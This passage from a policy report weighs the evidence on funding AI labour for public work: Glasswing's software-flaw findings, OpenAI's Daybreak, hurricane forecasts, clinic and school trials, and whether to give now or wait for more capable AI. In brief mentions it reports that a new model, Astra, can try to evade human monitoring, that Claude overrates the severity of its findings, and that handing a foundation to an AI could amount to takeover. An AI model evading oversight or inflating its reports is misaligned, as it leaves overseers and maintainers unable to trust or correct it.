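The difference matters most for the trend. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. On the dashboard, however, fixes rose slowly over roughly the same period, by 208 from the 421 that Garrity noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

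The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from two to more than 1,600. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice, and says that the company had just marked the repeats in its list. Garrity also seems to have misread this jump, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Garrity's September article has better evidence for that worry, since by then 18 flaws had turned out to have a patch before Anthropic reported them.

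VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither is a neutral judge. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger partly addresses this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can check these fingerprints against the details once Anthropic publishes them, but most details are still secret.

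### Whether the reported flaws were real and serious

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidate flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of all candidates. They counted a flaw as real even if somebody already knew about it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34 of them. Of those, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. This was an unusually hard test, because curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and other AI scanners had already searched it. A neglected library inside a hospital's records system would probably contain more undiscovered flaws.

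Claude also overrates how serious its findings are. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Claude's ratings are therefore little help to a maintainer who has time for only a few reports and must choose which to handle.

VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence against the project, since flaws are repaired to prevent exploitation, but it isn't evidence for the project because attackers might have ignored the other 440 anyway. Measuring the benefit would require comparing break-ins at organisations that installed the patches with break-ins at similar organisations that did not.

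### How much of the gain came from the model

Glasswing combined a new model with a lot of new money, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked separately at finding flaws and at exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about 15 tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

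Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large organisations publicly recorded, because it had no test of finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the best models. The counts were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and its partners were presumably searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

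Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter. Garrity's severity ratings, published three months later, cast some doubt on the second advantage, but fewer false alarms would still save engineers' time. A model that can build a working attack also saves them time, since the attack proves that the flaw is real.

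A funder without access to the restricted models could therefore still contribute by running an older model for longer, as long as it can also pay for the extra checking.

### Why companies repair faster than volunteers

Companies working on their own code have much better results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes these results to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

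OpenAI's figures are larger. SecurityWeek reports that human reviewers have confirmed more than 70,000 fixes since the company launched a preview of its Codex Security tool in March. Some of these are probably minor, and OpenAI has an interest in a high count, but it seems clear that agents can help a well-staffed company repair a lot of software. A foundation would still add the most where software maintainers are unpaid.

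Maintainers have to spend time reading a report even when it is wrong. Poireault (2026) found in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had gone from receiving about nine messages a month in its security inbox to about 70. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

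In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own software and sort the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything it found. Garrity objects that this moves the checking onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help. The maintainers agreed to it, but Anthropic has since discovered that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates, so some maintainers presumably received more than one report of the same flaw.

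### What would close the gap

The simplest improvement is to send maintainers fewer reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick, which runs its own small search, confirms each flaw before reporting it. It says 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported to 15 projects now have a fix. It's much easier to be careful with 120 flaws than with 38,000, but the gap between KIberblick's 80% and Anthropic's 12% suggests that funders should pay for checking before they pay for more searching.

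A maintainer can also act faster on a tested repair than on a description of a problem. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, security engineers check each finding, then work with the project on the patch and its tests. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and prepares patches in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). SC Media doesn't report how many patches maintainers had accepted.

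Athena is one of at least five such efforts that companies announced within two months. The Linux Foundation runs another, Akrites, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both joined. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* argues that AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can patch them. The US government has its own clearing house, Gold Eagle. If all these groups send reports to the same volunteers, they will recreate the problem they were set up to solve. A foundation might therefore do more good by getting them to share one queue than by starting another group.

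Open-source maintainers also need to be paid. After an outage in October took down a large share of websites that use PHP, Quintin (2026) pointed out in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that a few volunteers maintain the programming language in their free time, though nearly 70% of websites run on it. He wants companies to contribute money and people.

So far, technology companies have given more in AI credits than in money for salaries. The $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August consists of credits (TNW, 2026). In March, seven technology companies together gave $12.5 million to help software maintainers sort and repair the many flaws being reported, according to the Atlantic Council.

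By a rough calculation, a large funder could afford to try clearing the backlog of 4,458 unpatched flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If each flaw took an engineer two full weeks, at $150,000 a year per engineer, the work would cost about $26 million, or less than 0.02% of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. Money alone wouldn't be enough, because engineers need time to learn unfamiliar code and maintainers have to trust them before accepting their changes.

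In the longer run, it would be better to remove whole groups of flaws at once, and Anthropic's fund also supports this work. A large share of the flaws on the dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it. Rewriting old code in a language that prevents such errors is slow and tedious, and volunteers are unlikely to spend years on it. AI agents might be well suited to the job, if someone tests the new code thoroughly before a hospital relies on it.

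### OpenAI's $1 billion for essential services

OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders is the largest commitment to protective AI labour so far. It is open to water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It began in the United States in September 2026, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries.

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI's actual cost is running the models and providing the support, which may come to well under $1 billion. OpenAI wants defenders to use all the credit within six months, or about $5.5 million a day.

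Most small utilities will run out of staff time to check the AI's work before they run out of credit. In the earlier hospital repair example, each $3 of AI work needed $60 of checking. At that ratio, using the whole $1 billion would require $20 billion of checking. The real ratio should be much lower, because Daybreak covers many other tasks and agents can do some of the checking. But a town's water company with one IT employee can't review much code in six months, and that employee would also have to supervise the agents. The Straits Times reported that on the day OpenAI announced the programme, it also released a new model, Astra, which it said can at times try to evade human monitoring.

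There is little finished work to report yet. OpenAI says that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations were using Daybreak when it made the pledge, but many of these organisations were security companies, defence organisations or police forces. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. Their staff used this support to check code, develop patches and confirm that they worked while water service continued. OpenAI hasn't said how many flaws they fixed.

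OpenAI's *Defense Factory Playbook*, its guide to running such agents, already suggests better measures: where findings stall, how much human effort the work takes, and whether fixes close security gaps faster without breaking services. OpenAI could publish these figures for each type of organisation in the programme.

OpenAI could also measure the benefit, because it can't help everyone at once. A pilot with MS-ISAC, which provides security help to thousands of American public bodies, will start with a small group of them. If more apply than the pilot can take, OpenAI could choose by lottery. Six months later, independent testers could try to break into the systems of both the applicants that were chosen and those that weren't, and compare the results. The testing would cost very little compared with $1 billion, and other funders would learn whether the approach is worth copying.

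### Forecasting hurricanes

AI has a clearer record in weather forecasting, where every prediction can be checked against the actual weather within days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a specialised system trained on decades of global weather data and records of past storms. The version the company released in June 2025 produced 50 possible scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead. Forecasters can use these to see the storm's most likely path and how uncertain it is.

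The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, as Agence France-Presse reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the Center's, and its forecasts of storms' strength were about as good.

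Half a season contains few storms, so the 30% could shrink. The scores also measure forecast quality, not lives saved. An extra day of warning helps a city only if it orders the evacuation earlier and people leave. The benefit is still more plausible than most, because emergency managers already know how to use a better forecast.

Like AlphaFold's success, AI's success in hurricane forecasting is only weak support for buying a general AI workforce, because the forecasting model can't write the evacuation order or find buses for a nursing home. Funders can still borrow the way hurricane forecasts are scored. Other agencies could record their AI predictions in advance and publish how they turned out.

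### A clinic trial and a school trial

The best evidence on health and education comes from two studies in Africa. Both used models that are now old, and both tested AI tools rather than a directed AI workforce.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied an AI tool at 15 primary care clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal and interrupted the clinician only when it detected a possible mistake. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. In a sample of visits reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda's scale, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

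Fewer errors should lead to healthier patients, but the study didn't establish that they did. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would have taken roughly 25,000 patients in each group, more than the study had even counting those who didn't answer. The physicians also judged the care from written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI helped run the study, which is another reason to want an independent trial with longer follow-up.

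The improvement at Penda also depended on fitting the tool into the normal visit and actively encouraging clinicians to respond to its warnings. A foundation that copied the software without this effort would probably get much less from it.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in Nigeria. Researchers randomly chose which secondary school students could join. For six weeks, those students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. On a wider test that included digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

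De Simone and colleagues equate this with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because students there normally learn little in a year. The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the AI, the teachers, the computers and the additional hours. An ordinary after-school English class might have produced part of the gain. A better trial would give every group the same hours with a teacher, add the AI for only some groups, and test the students again a year later without it.

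Despite these limits, the two studies are more useful to a funder than most of the cyber counts because they compared people who had the AI with people who did not. Six weeks of lessons or a few months of clinic visits were enough to produce useful results, so lack of time is a poor reason not to evaluate a new programme.

### Wrong answers about voting

AI can also make a public service worse. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or outdated. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

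Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

The test counted bad answers but not how many people lost their vote because of them, and some voters would have checked with an official source. But a person who turns up a day late can't vote, so the acceptable error rate is much lower than for a chatbot that gives museum opening hours. If an election office sent 100,000 questions to a service that was wrong 14% of the time, 14,000 answers would be wrong.

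The same models can solve research problems in physics, so the failure probably has more to do with a lack of current information than a lack of intelligence. Election rules vary between places and change close to the vote. An election office could let the AI answer only from the office's own up-to-date pages, test it every week and pass uncertain cases to staff. A foundation could pay for that at modest cost, and most of the money would go on keeping the pages correct.

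### Grant programmes that are too new to judge

The OpenAI Foundation's own programmes mostly pay for data and people, unlike Daybreak, which belongs to the company the Foundation controls. The table lists the Foundation's programmes alongside the cyber programmes.

| Programme | Money promised | What it mainly buys | Part that buys AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million | Use of Claude | Nearly all |
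| Anthropic's open-source fund | $35 million | Use of Claude | Nearly all |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Use of OpenAI's models, training, support | Probably most |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Data, and the staff and laboratories to collect it | Probably little |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | Whatever the nonprofits choose | Unknown |
| Cities Deliver | $50 million | Projects with city governments | Unknown |

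The Foundation's first life-science programme, AI for Alzheimer's, began in April 2026 and aims to help scientists use AI to develop better treatments for the disease. Mahajan and Trefethen do not say how its budget is split between laboratory work, data and running models. Until there are trial results, a funder can judge only whether the programme produces ideas that pass laboratory tests.

Public Data for Health produces material for AI to work on later. Besides OpenADMET, it supports CTD Commons, which will try to obtain the files of failed drug programmes, including their correspondence with American regulators. Companies usually keep these files private, so other researchers can unknowingly repeat expensive mistakes. The University of North Carolina will study hundreds of tumours to learn which targets appear on the surface of cancer cells and how strongly patients' immune systems react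 to them. That should help researchers design personalised cancer vaccines.

These grants pay for almost no AI labour, but they could make the AI labour that others buy more useful. Agents could compare thousands of files on failed drugs within days, once someone persuades the companies to release them. An early measure of success would be how many companies release their files. Later, the Foundation could check whether models trained on the new data predict the results of experiments outside their training data.

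The People-First AI Fund gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October, an average of about $307,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) explains that the grants are unrestricted and that recipients can use any company's AI or none, so the grants don't tie them to OpenAI's products. The Foundation therefore can't know in advance how much AI labour the grants will pay for, if any. For example, a legal aid office may spend its whole grant on a lawyer, which may benefit its clients.

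One recipient, the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, was using AI in its back office before the grant while helping rural schools claim public money for mental health services. It reports that the schools doubled their revenue from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and that three times as many students received care. Nobody has compared these schools with similar ones that had the same help without AI, and skilled staff who understood Medicaid's rules may account for most of the improvement.

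Cities Deliver, the partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation, is newer still; applications closed on 29 November. It will make grants of between $500,000 and $2 million to organisations that work with city governments, so the $50 million could pay for 25 to 100 projects. The partners hope to reach up to 100 million residents, or 50 cents per person, though a resident who receives a single text message might count as "reached".

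The Rockefeller Foundation also plans follow-on grants for three earlier projects: flood alerts in Rio de Janeiro, dengue forecasts in the Colombian city of Cali, and a service Cape Town residents can use to contact the city. The dengue project would expand to Cartagena. Before it does, Cartagena could write down how it would respond to a warning, such as where it would send mosquito-control teams. After a warning, it could record whether it sent them and how many people fell ill.

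## Whether to spend now or wait for more capable AI

The OpenAI Foundation could pay for Cartagena's dengue warnings this year, or it could keep its OpenAI shares until about 2029, when they may be worth more and AI may do the same work better and at lower cost. In a podcast for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that philanthropists who take very advanced AI seriously should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion. In August 2026 Manifund, which regrants donors' money to charitable projects, published a reply urging large donors to give much more now.

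According to Manifund, MacAskill estimated in an early draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. MacAskill may have changed his estimate since that draft, and Forethought's own summary of the podcast gives no percentage.

### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who expects AI to transform the world could plausibly multiply an investment by 10 to 100, because the stock market doesn't seem to have priced in that transformation. A commenter on Manifund's post objected that anyone who could reliably find such returns should start a trading firm. The extremely strong performance of AI shares in recent years doesn't show that they are still cheap.

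The high end of the range is also harder for a very large shareholder to reach. At OpenAI's spring valuation of $852 billion, a hundredfold gain would make the company worth $85 trillion, well over half of what the world now produces in a year. An intelligence explosion might make the economy big enough for that, but OpenAI's recent revenue suggests it won't happen soon. EconoTimes reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

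The second reason to wait is that money is hard to spend well when every project needs people. A charity that grows from ten staff to a thousand has to recruit and train the new staff and find managers for them. If AI could fully replace human workers, a foundation could set up the equivalent of a thousand-person organisation about as fast as it could rent the compute.

Intellectual work would also become cheap relative to other things. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They think the patent system would then stop making sense. A foundation might, for instance, get a thousand possible drugs designed for what one used to cost, while drug companies were still working out what a patent was worth.

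Unlike many donors who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), MacAskill and Davidson don't treat its arrival as a deadline for spending. They think money will still be useful during the intelligence explosion, and some needs may appear only then. They worry, for example, about a world in which only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A foundation with money left could pay for other people's access.

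MacAskill still favours some giving now, since he thinks there are good opportunities for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks that spending that lets a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time will often be better than either ordinary donations or investment. A buyer of AI labour could prepare in this way by testing agents on old grants, training people to check the agents' work or negotiating a supply of inference.

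### Manifund's reply

Manifund accepts that AI investments could have very high returns, but points out that other donors hold the same investments. Much of the money that will eventually go to charity is already in Anthropic and OpenAI shares that their owners can't yet sell. If those shares rise tenfold, almost every donor's budget will rise tenfold too.

Its example is a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the philanthropic funding, which implies a total of $2 billion. Suppose the donor waits and the $1 billion becomes $10 billion. Meanwhile, other donors, who would give $100 billion a year at today's share prices, also become ten times richer and give $1 trillion a year. The donor then provides 1% of the funding instead of 50%. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding, waiting reduces this donor's impact by 98%.

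Manifund also thinks donations create later opportunities. New organisations need time to work out what to do, build trust among staff and gain legitimacy with outsiders. Early grants let a funder see what worked and improve. Manifund therefore sees little difference between MacAskill's ordinary donations and his preparatory ones, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks from the percentages.

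Manifund's third argument is that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. This is a reply to MacAskill, whom Manifund quotes as suggesting that a donor could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". A foundation could avoid this by having people direct the agents and check their work, but it would then need a great many people, and the hiring limit that AI was supposed to remove would partly come back.

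The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on Manifund's post, is harsher. He thinks saved money will be worth far less because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning, with plenty of funding and few decisions left to influence. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the danger the donor is worried about. Manifund's post attributes part of the dispute to different views of the future. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the possible futures vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. Donors who agree have more reason to save money for the period when people settle the rights and institutions of the new world.

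Manifund argues less convincingly about where the money should go. Its main example is elections, on which it expects Americans to spend $20 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation couldn't follow this advice, because American law bars charities from supporting candidates. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it has an interest in donors giving early.

### A test that fits both views

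A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, puts the two cases side by side. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of useful work today. If the foundation invests the dollar, it will later have R dollars, and each of them will buy g units of work, so it can pay for R × g units. But the next unit of work may do less good by then, because other people have already done the most valuable things. Let d be the value of the next unit later as a fraction of its value today. Waiting then does more good if

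R × g × d > 1

If R = 10 and g = 5, the foundation can buy 50 times as much work by waiting. If d is 1/100, meaning the next unit of work does a hundredth as much good as it does today, the result is 0.5 and the foundation should spend now. If d is 1/20, the result is 2.5 and it should wait. It breaks even when d is 1/50.

Both sides accept that R could be large and expect AI to do more work per dollar. They differ much more about d. In Manifund's example, total funding rises 500-fold, from $2 billion to $1 trillion a year. If each dollar also buys five times as much work, funders together pay for 2,500 times as much work. The result then depends on how quickly extra work loses its value.

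| How the value of the next unit falls as total work grows | d | R × g × d |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to total work | 1/2,500 | 0.02 |
| With the square root of total work | 1/50 | 1 |
| With the cube root of total work | about 1/14 | about 3.7 |

The first row is Manifund's model, since 0.02 is the donor's 1% share divided by the original 50%. Cheaper AI labour doesn't help the donor in this row. If g were 50 instead of 5, everyone else's money would also buy ten times as much, and the result would still be 0.02. MacAskill's position depends on something more like the third row, where there is so much useful work to do that even an enormous increase in labour doesn't use up the best of it.

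A funder that doubles its grants in a small field now soon runs out of excellent people and has to support weaker ones. One informal estimate from early 2026 is that doubling the spending of AI safety charities would cut the value of the next dollar by about half, as in Manifund's model. If a funder could hire unlimited excellent AI researchers, that value would fall more slowly, but it would still fall as the most important questions were answered.

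The numbers for g are also somewhat doubtful. In the hospital repair example, where an engineer's hour of checking cost twenty times as much as the AI, free AI would lower the cost of an accepted repair only from $78.75 to $75, so g would be 1.05. For g to reach 5, the cost would have to fall to $15.75, and most of that saving would have to come from faster checking. A foundation could raise g for all its later work by paying for better checking tools now.

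Multiplying the averages of the three numbers can also mislead a funder, because high returns, cheap AI labour and rich rival donors are likely to arrive together. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the boom, shares grow to 19 times their present value (R), a dollar buys nine times as much work (g), and the next unit of work is worth 1/200 of its present value (d), so the product is about 0.86. In the slow future, share and AI prices stay the same and the next unit is worth half as much, so the product is 0.5. Both results are below 1, so waiting is worse in either future. But the averages are R = 10, g = 5 and d = about 0.25, and their product is more than 12, which wrongly suggests a very strong case for waiting.

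### How much new money charities can absorb

Estimates of d have to start with how much money is coming. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Giving away 10% a year would come to $40 billion, roughly what five Gates Foundations spend in a year. Berger thought 10% was not a crazy assumption, but warned that the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

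In his conversation with Berger, the political theorist Rob Reich noted that in earlier waves of new wealth even rich people gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate the new donors would give $4 billion to $6 billion. He also worries that they will put their money in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Suppose the other donors in Manifund's example would give $5 billion a year instead of $100 billion. After the tenfold rise they would give $50 billion, and the patient donor's $10 billion would be a sixth of the total. Giving now would still be better, but by a factor of three instead of fifty.

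Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed $50 billion a year in the essay that started this discussion. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, repeats her point that this sum would cover the yearly budgets of 100 GiveWells (GiveWell recommends charities that help poor people) or 333 Arc Institutes, which do biomedical research. Only one of each exists, so somebody would have to create the others or find another use for the money.

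The new money is smaller relative to charity as a whole. Americans already give about $600 billion a year, and Berger points out that an extra $40 billion would only roughly replace the US government's 2025 cuts to foreign aid. So d depends a great deal on the cause, and even Manifund's own model gives a very different answer for a $600 billion field than for a $2 billion one. If AI donors eventually added their $1 trillion a year to the present $600 billion, total funding would rise about 2.7-fold. With g = 5, the total amount of work would rise about 13-fold, and R × g × d would be about 3.8, which favours waiting.

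That result overstates the case for waiting if the donor funds malaria charities. AI might make the world so rich, or medicine so cheap, that far fewer people need a donor's help. Reich argues more generally that people who expect abundance within 10 or 20 years have a stronger reason to give now, because fewer causes may need charity afterwards. A larger budget in 2030 also can't help a child who dies of malaria in 2027.

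For the public work in this proposal, d probably varies from project to project. Repairing a particular hospital system is worth nothing once someone else has repaired it or an attacker has done the damage. Defences that take years to build may not be ready in time if funding comes late, however much is spent. Denkenberger, a commenter on Manifund's post, gives the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks this work should come well before AGI because the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as AGI approaches. It makes more sense to wait on armchair research. A theorem in social choice theory will probably be much cheaper to prove in 2029 and just as useful, unless someone needs it to design an institution in 2028.

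Berger says donors who have cash today should probably spend it faster. They can fill the most cost-effective gaps before the new money arrives and help build organisations that will be able to use that money. Coefficient Giving is trying to do this itself. His advice applies less directly to Anthropic's staff, who can't yet sell most of their shares, though they could plan their first grants now.

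### Learning that money can't hurry

MacAskill has a serious doubt about his own argument, which is that giving well on a large scale may require learning from real events, one after another, and more AI labour may not speed this up. If so, a donor who saves everything until the intelligence explosion will then have a huge budget but no experience of giving it away.

Warren Weaver's career shows how long such learning can take. He took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences work in 1932. According to FreakTakes, he put about 80% of his budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. For the first five years, many of the key experiments failed or barely worked. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of which went to people Rockefeller had funded, on average about twenty years before they won.

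An AI workforce might have read every paper on proteins for Weaver in a day. Somebody would still have had to build instruments for a science that had little besides the optical microscope, and find out which physicists could do good biology. Weaver is also a famous success, and newsletters are less likely to cover a funder who backed a field for twenty years and saw it fail.

A funder can learn other things faster, finding out within weeks whether agents repair software well and within days whether a proof is correct. MacAskill's doubt is therefore most worrying for health, schools and government, where a foundation learns which grantees to trust by watching how they use their grants.

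A learning limit would restrict how much a patient donor could give later. If a foundation could at most triple its giving each year without losing control of quality, giving $1 billion in 2026 would let it give $27 billion in 2029. Giving $41 million in 2026, the amount the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025, would let it give only about $1.1 billion in 2029, however much its shares had risen. The real limit may be looser, since the OpenAI Foundation has gone from $41 million to $1 billion of approved grants in about a year, but nobody knows yet how good those grants are. Manifund doubts that anyone can increase their giving quickly and do it well, and names MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions, as the classic case. It gives no evidence that Scott's gifts went badly.

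A donor's values may also drift over a long period of saving, a risk that MacAskill and Davidson discuss. If a donor has a 10% chance each year of losing interest in the original cause, there is a 73% chance that the interest survives three years, which would reduce a result of 2.5 in the test to about 1.8. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. But a constitution strict enough to stop later trustees from betraying the cause may also stop them from responding to unforeseen events, and the freedom to respond was a large part of the reason for waiting. Institutions also drift; OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years, as Gioino reported.

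MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $5,000 can give all of it to the best project they know of today, while someone with $5 billion would run out of top projects and have to fund worse ones, so they lose less by saving part of the money. If a small donor waits, much richer people will also probably have funded the obvious projects already. Someone who gives a few thousand dollars a year to a refugee charity therefore has little reason to stop because of a forecast about AI in 2029.

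### Whether the OpenAI Foundation gives too little

The OpenAI Foundation is the extreme case of a large donor. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. A 1% rise in the value of its year-end holdings would now add $1.67 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum that Taylor promised for a year of grants.

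American private foundations have to pay out 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how it still qualifies as a public charity. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, subject to the rule.

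The Foundation is slow by the standards of both sides in the dispute over timing. IT之家 reported that it approved $1 billion in grants in eight months. At that pace, it would approve about $5.6 billion by the end of 2029, or 3.4% of its holdings at the end of 2025. MacAskill's 5% of those holdings would be $8.4 billion, and Manifund's 30–50% would be $50 billion to $84 billion. Even if the Foundation spent its whole $25 billion commitment by the end of 2029, it would reach only half of Manifund's lower figure.

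A patient foundation could give faster without giving up much money later. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year for three years and gave away the proceeds, it would still have 86% of the shares it started with, whether the price rose tenfold or fell by half. So even if waiting is right for most of the money, the Foundation would give up only 14% of its later budget in exchange for three years of finished work and experience. If OpenAI's shares crashed in 2028, the money it had already given away would be safe. The Foundation could also sell shares without losing control of OpenAI, because its right to appoint the company's board comes from a special class of shares.

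The Foundation has a conflict of interest. Essentially the same people sit on its board and the company's, and a large sale of shares might lower the share price. Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they found it hard to see how one board could both pursue a charitable mission and maximise a company's profits. Publishing a schedule of sales in advance would make it harder for the board to delay giving for the company's sake, and might alarm investors less than a sudden sale.

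The best defence of the present pace is that a new foundation can't direct $8 billion a year well. Coefficient Giving first directed more than $1 billion in a year in 2025, more than a decade after it began. It now has about 180 staff, so $1 billion a year is about $5.6 million per person. At that ratio, the OpenAI Foundation would need about 1,500 people to give $8.4 billion a year. Reich advises the Foundation not to be afraid to hire more staff.

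The defence explains a slow first year better than a slow third year. To reach 5% a year in 2028, the Foundation would have to nearly triple its giving in 2027 and again in 2028. It could pass some of the money to experienced funders while it hires. Reich also suggests GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, as a baseline for donors who are unsure what to do. Before the Foundation buys $100 million of inference, or saves $100 million to buy some later, it could ask whether the AI's work is likely to do more good than handing out the cash.

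## How to divide money and AI capacity across scenarios

Even a foundation that gives away billions of dollars a year has to divide its money between AI agents now, physical goods such as masks and air-cleaning equipment, and a reserve for better agents later. The best split depends on how fast AI improves and who will be able to buy the best models. Nobody knows the answer to either question, but a funder can work out what it would want in each scenario and favour spending that does well in several.

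### Four scenarios that would change what a funder buys

A foundation's ability to buy AI from any company at all, the speed of AI progress, and the range of jobs AI can do all matter a great deal. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the best model makes little difference if the foundation can buy from both.

| Scenario | Jobs for an AI workforce to take first | What a funder must finish beforehand |
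|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | Software repairs, translation and casework that existing staff can check | Little, though trials with comparison groups should start early |
| Fast progress, best models on sale | Repairing flaws before attackers find them; AI safety research | Physical defences, new data, trained checkers, a list of approved jobs |
| Fast progress, best models withheld | Defensive searches with older models; work through partners that have access | Physical defences and binding agreements on access |
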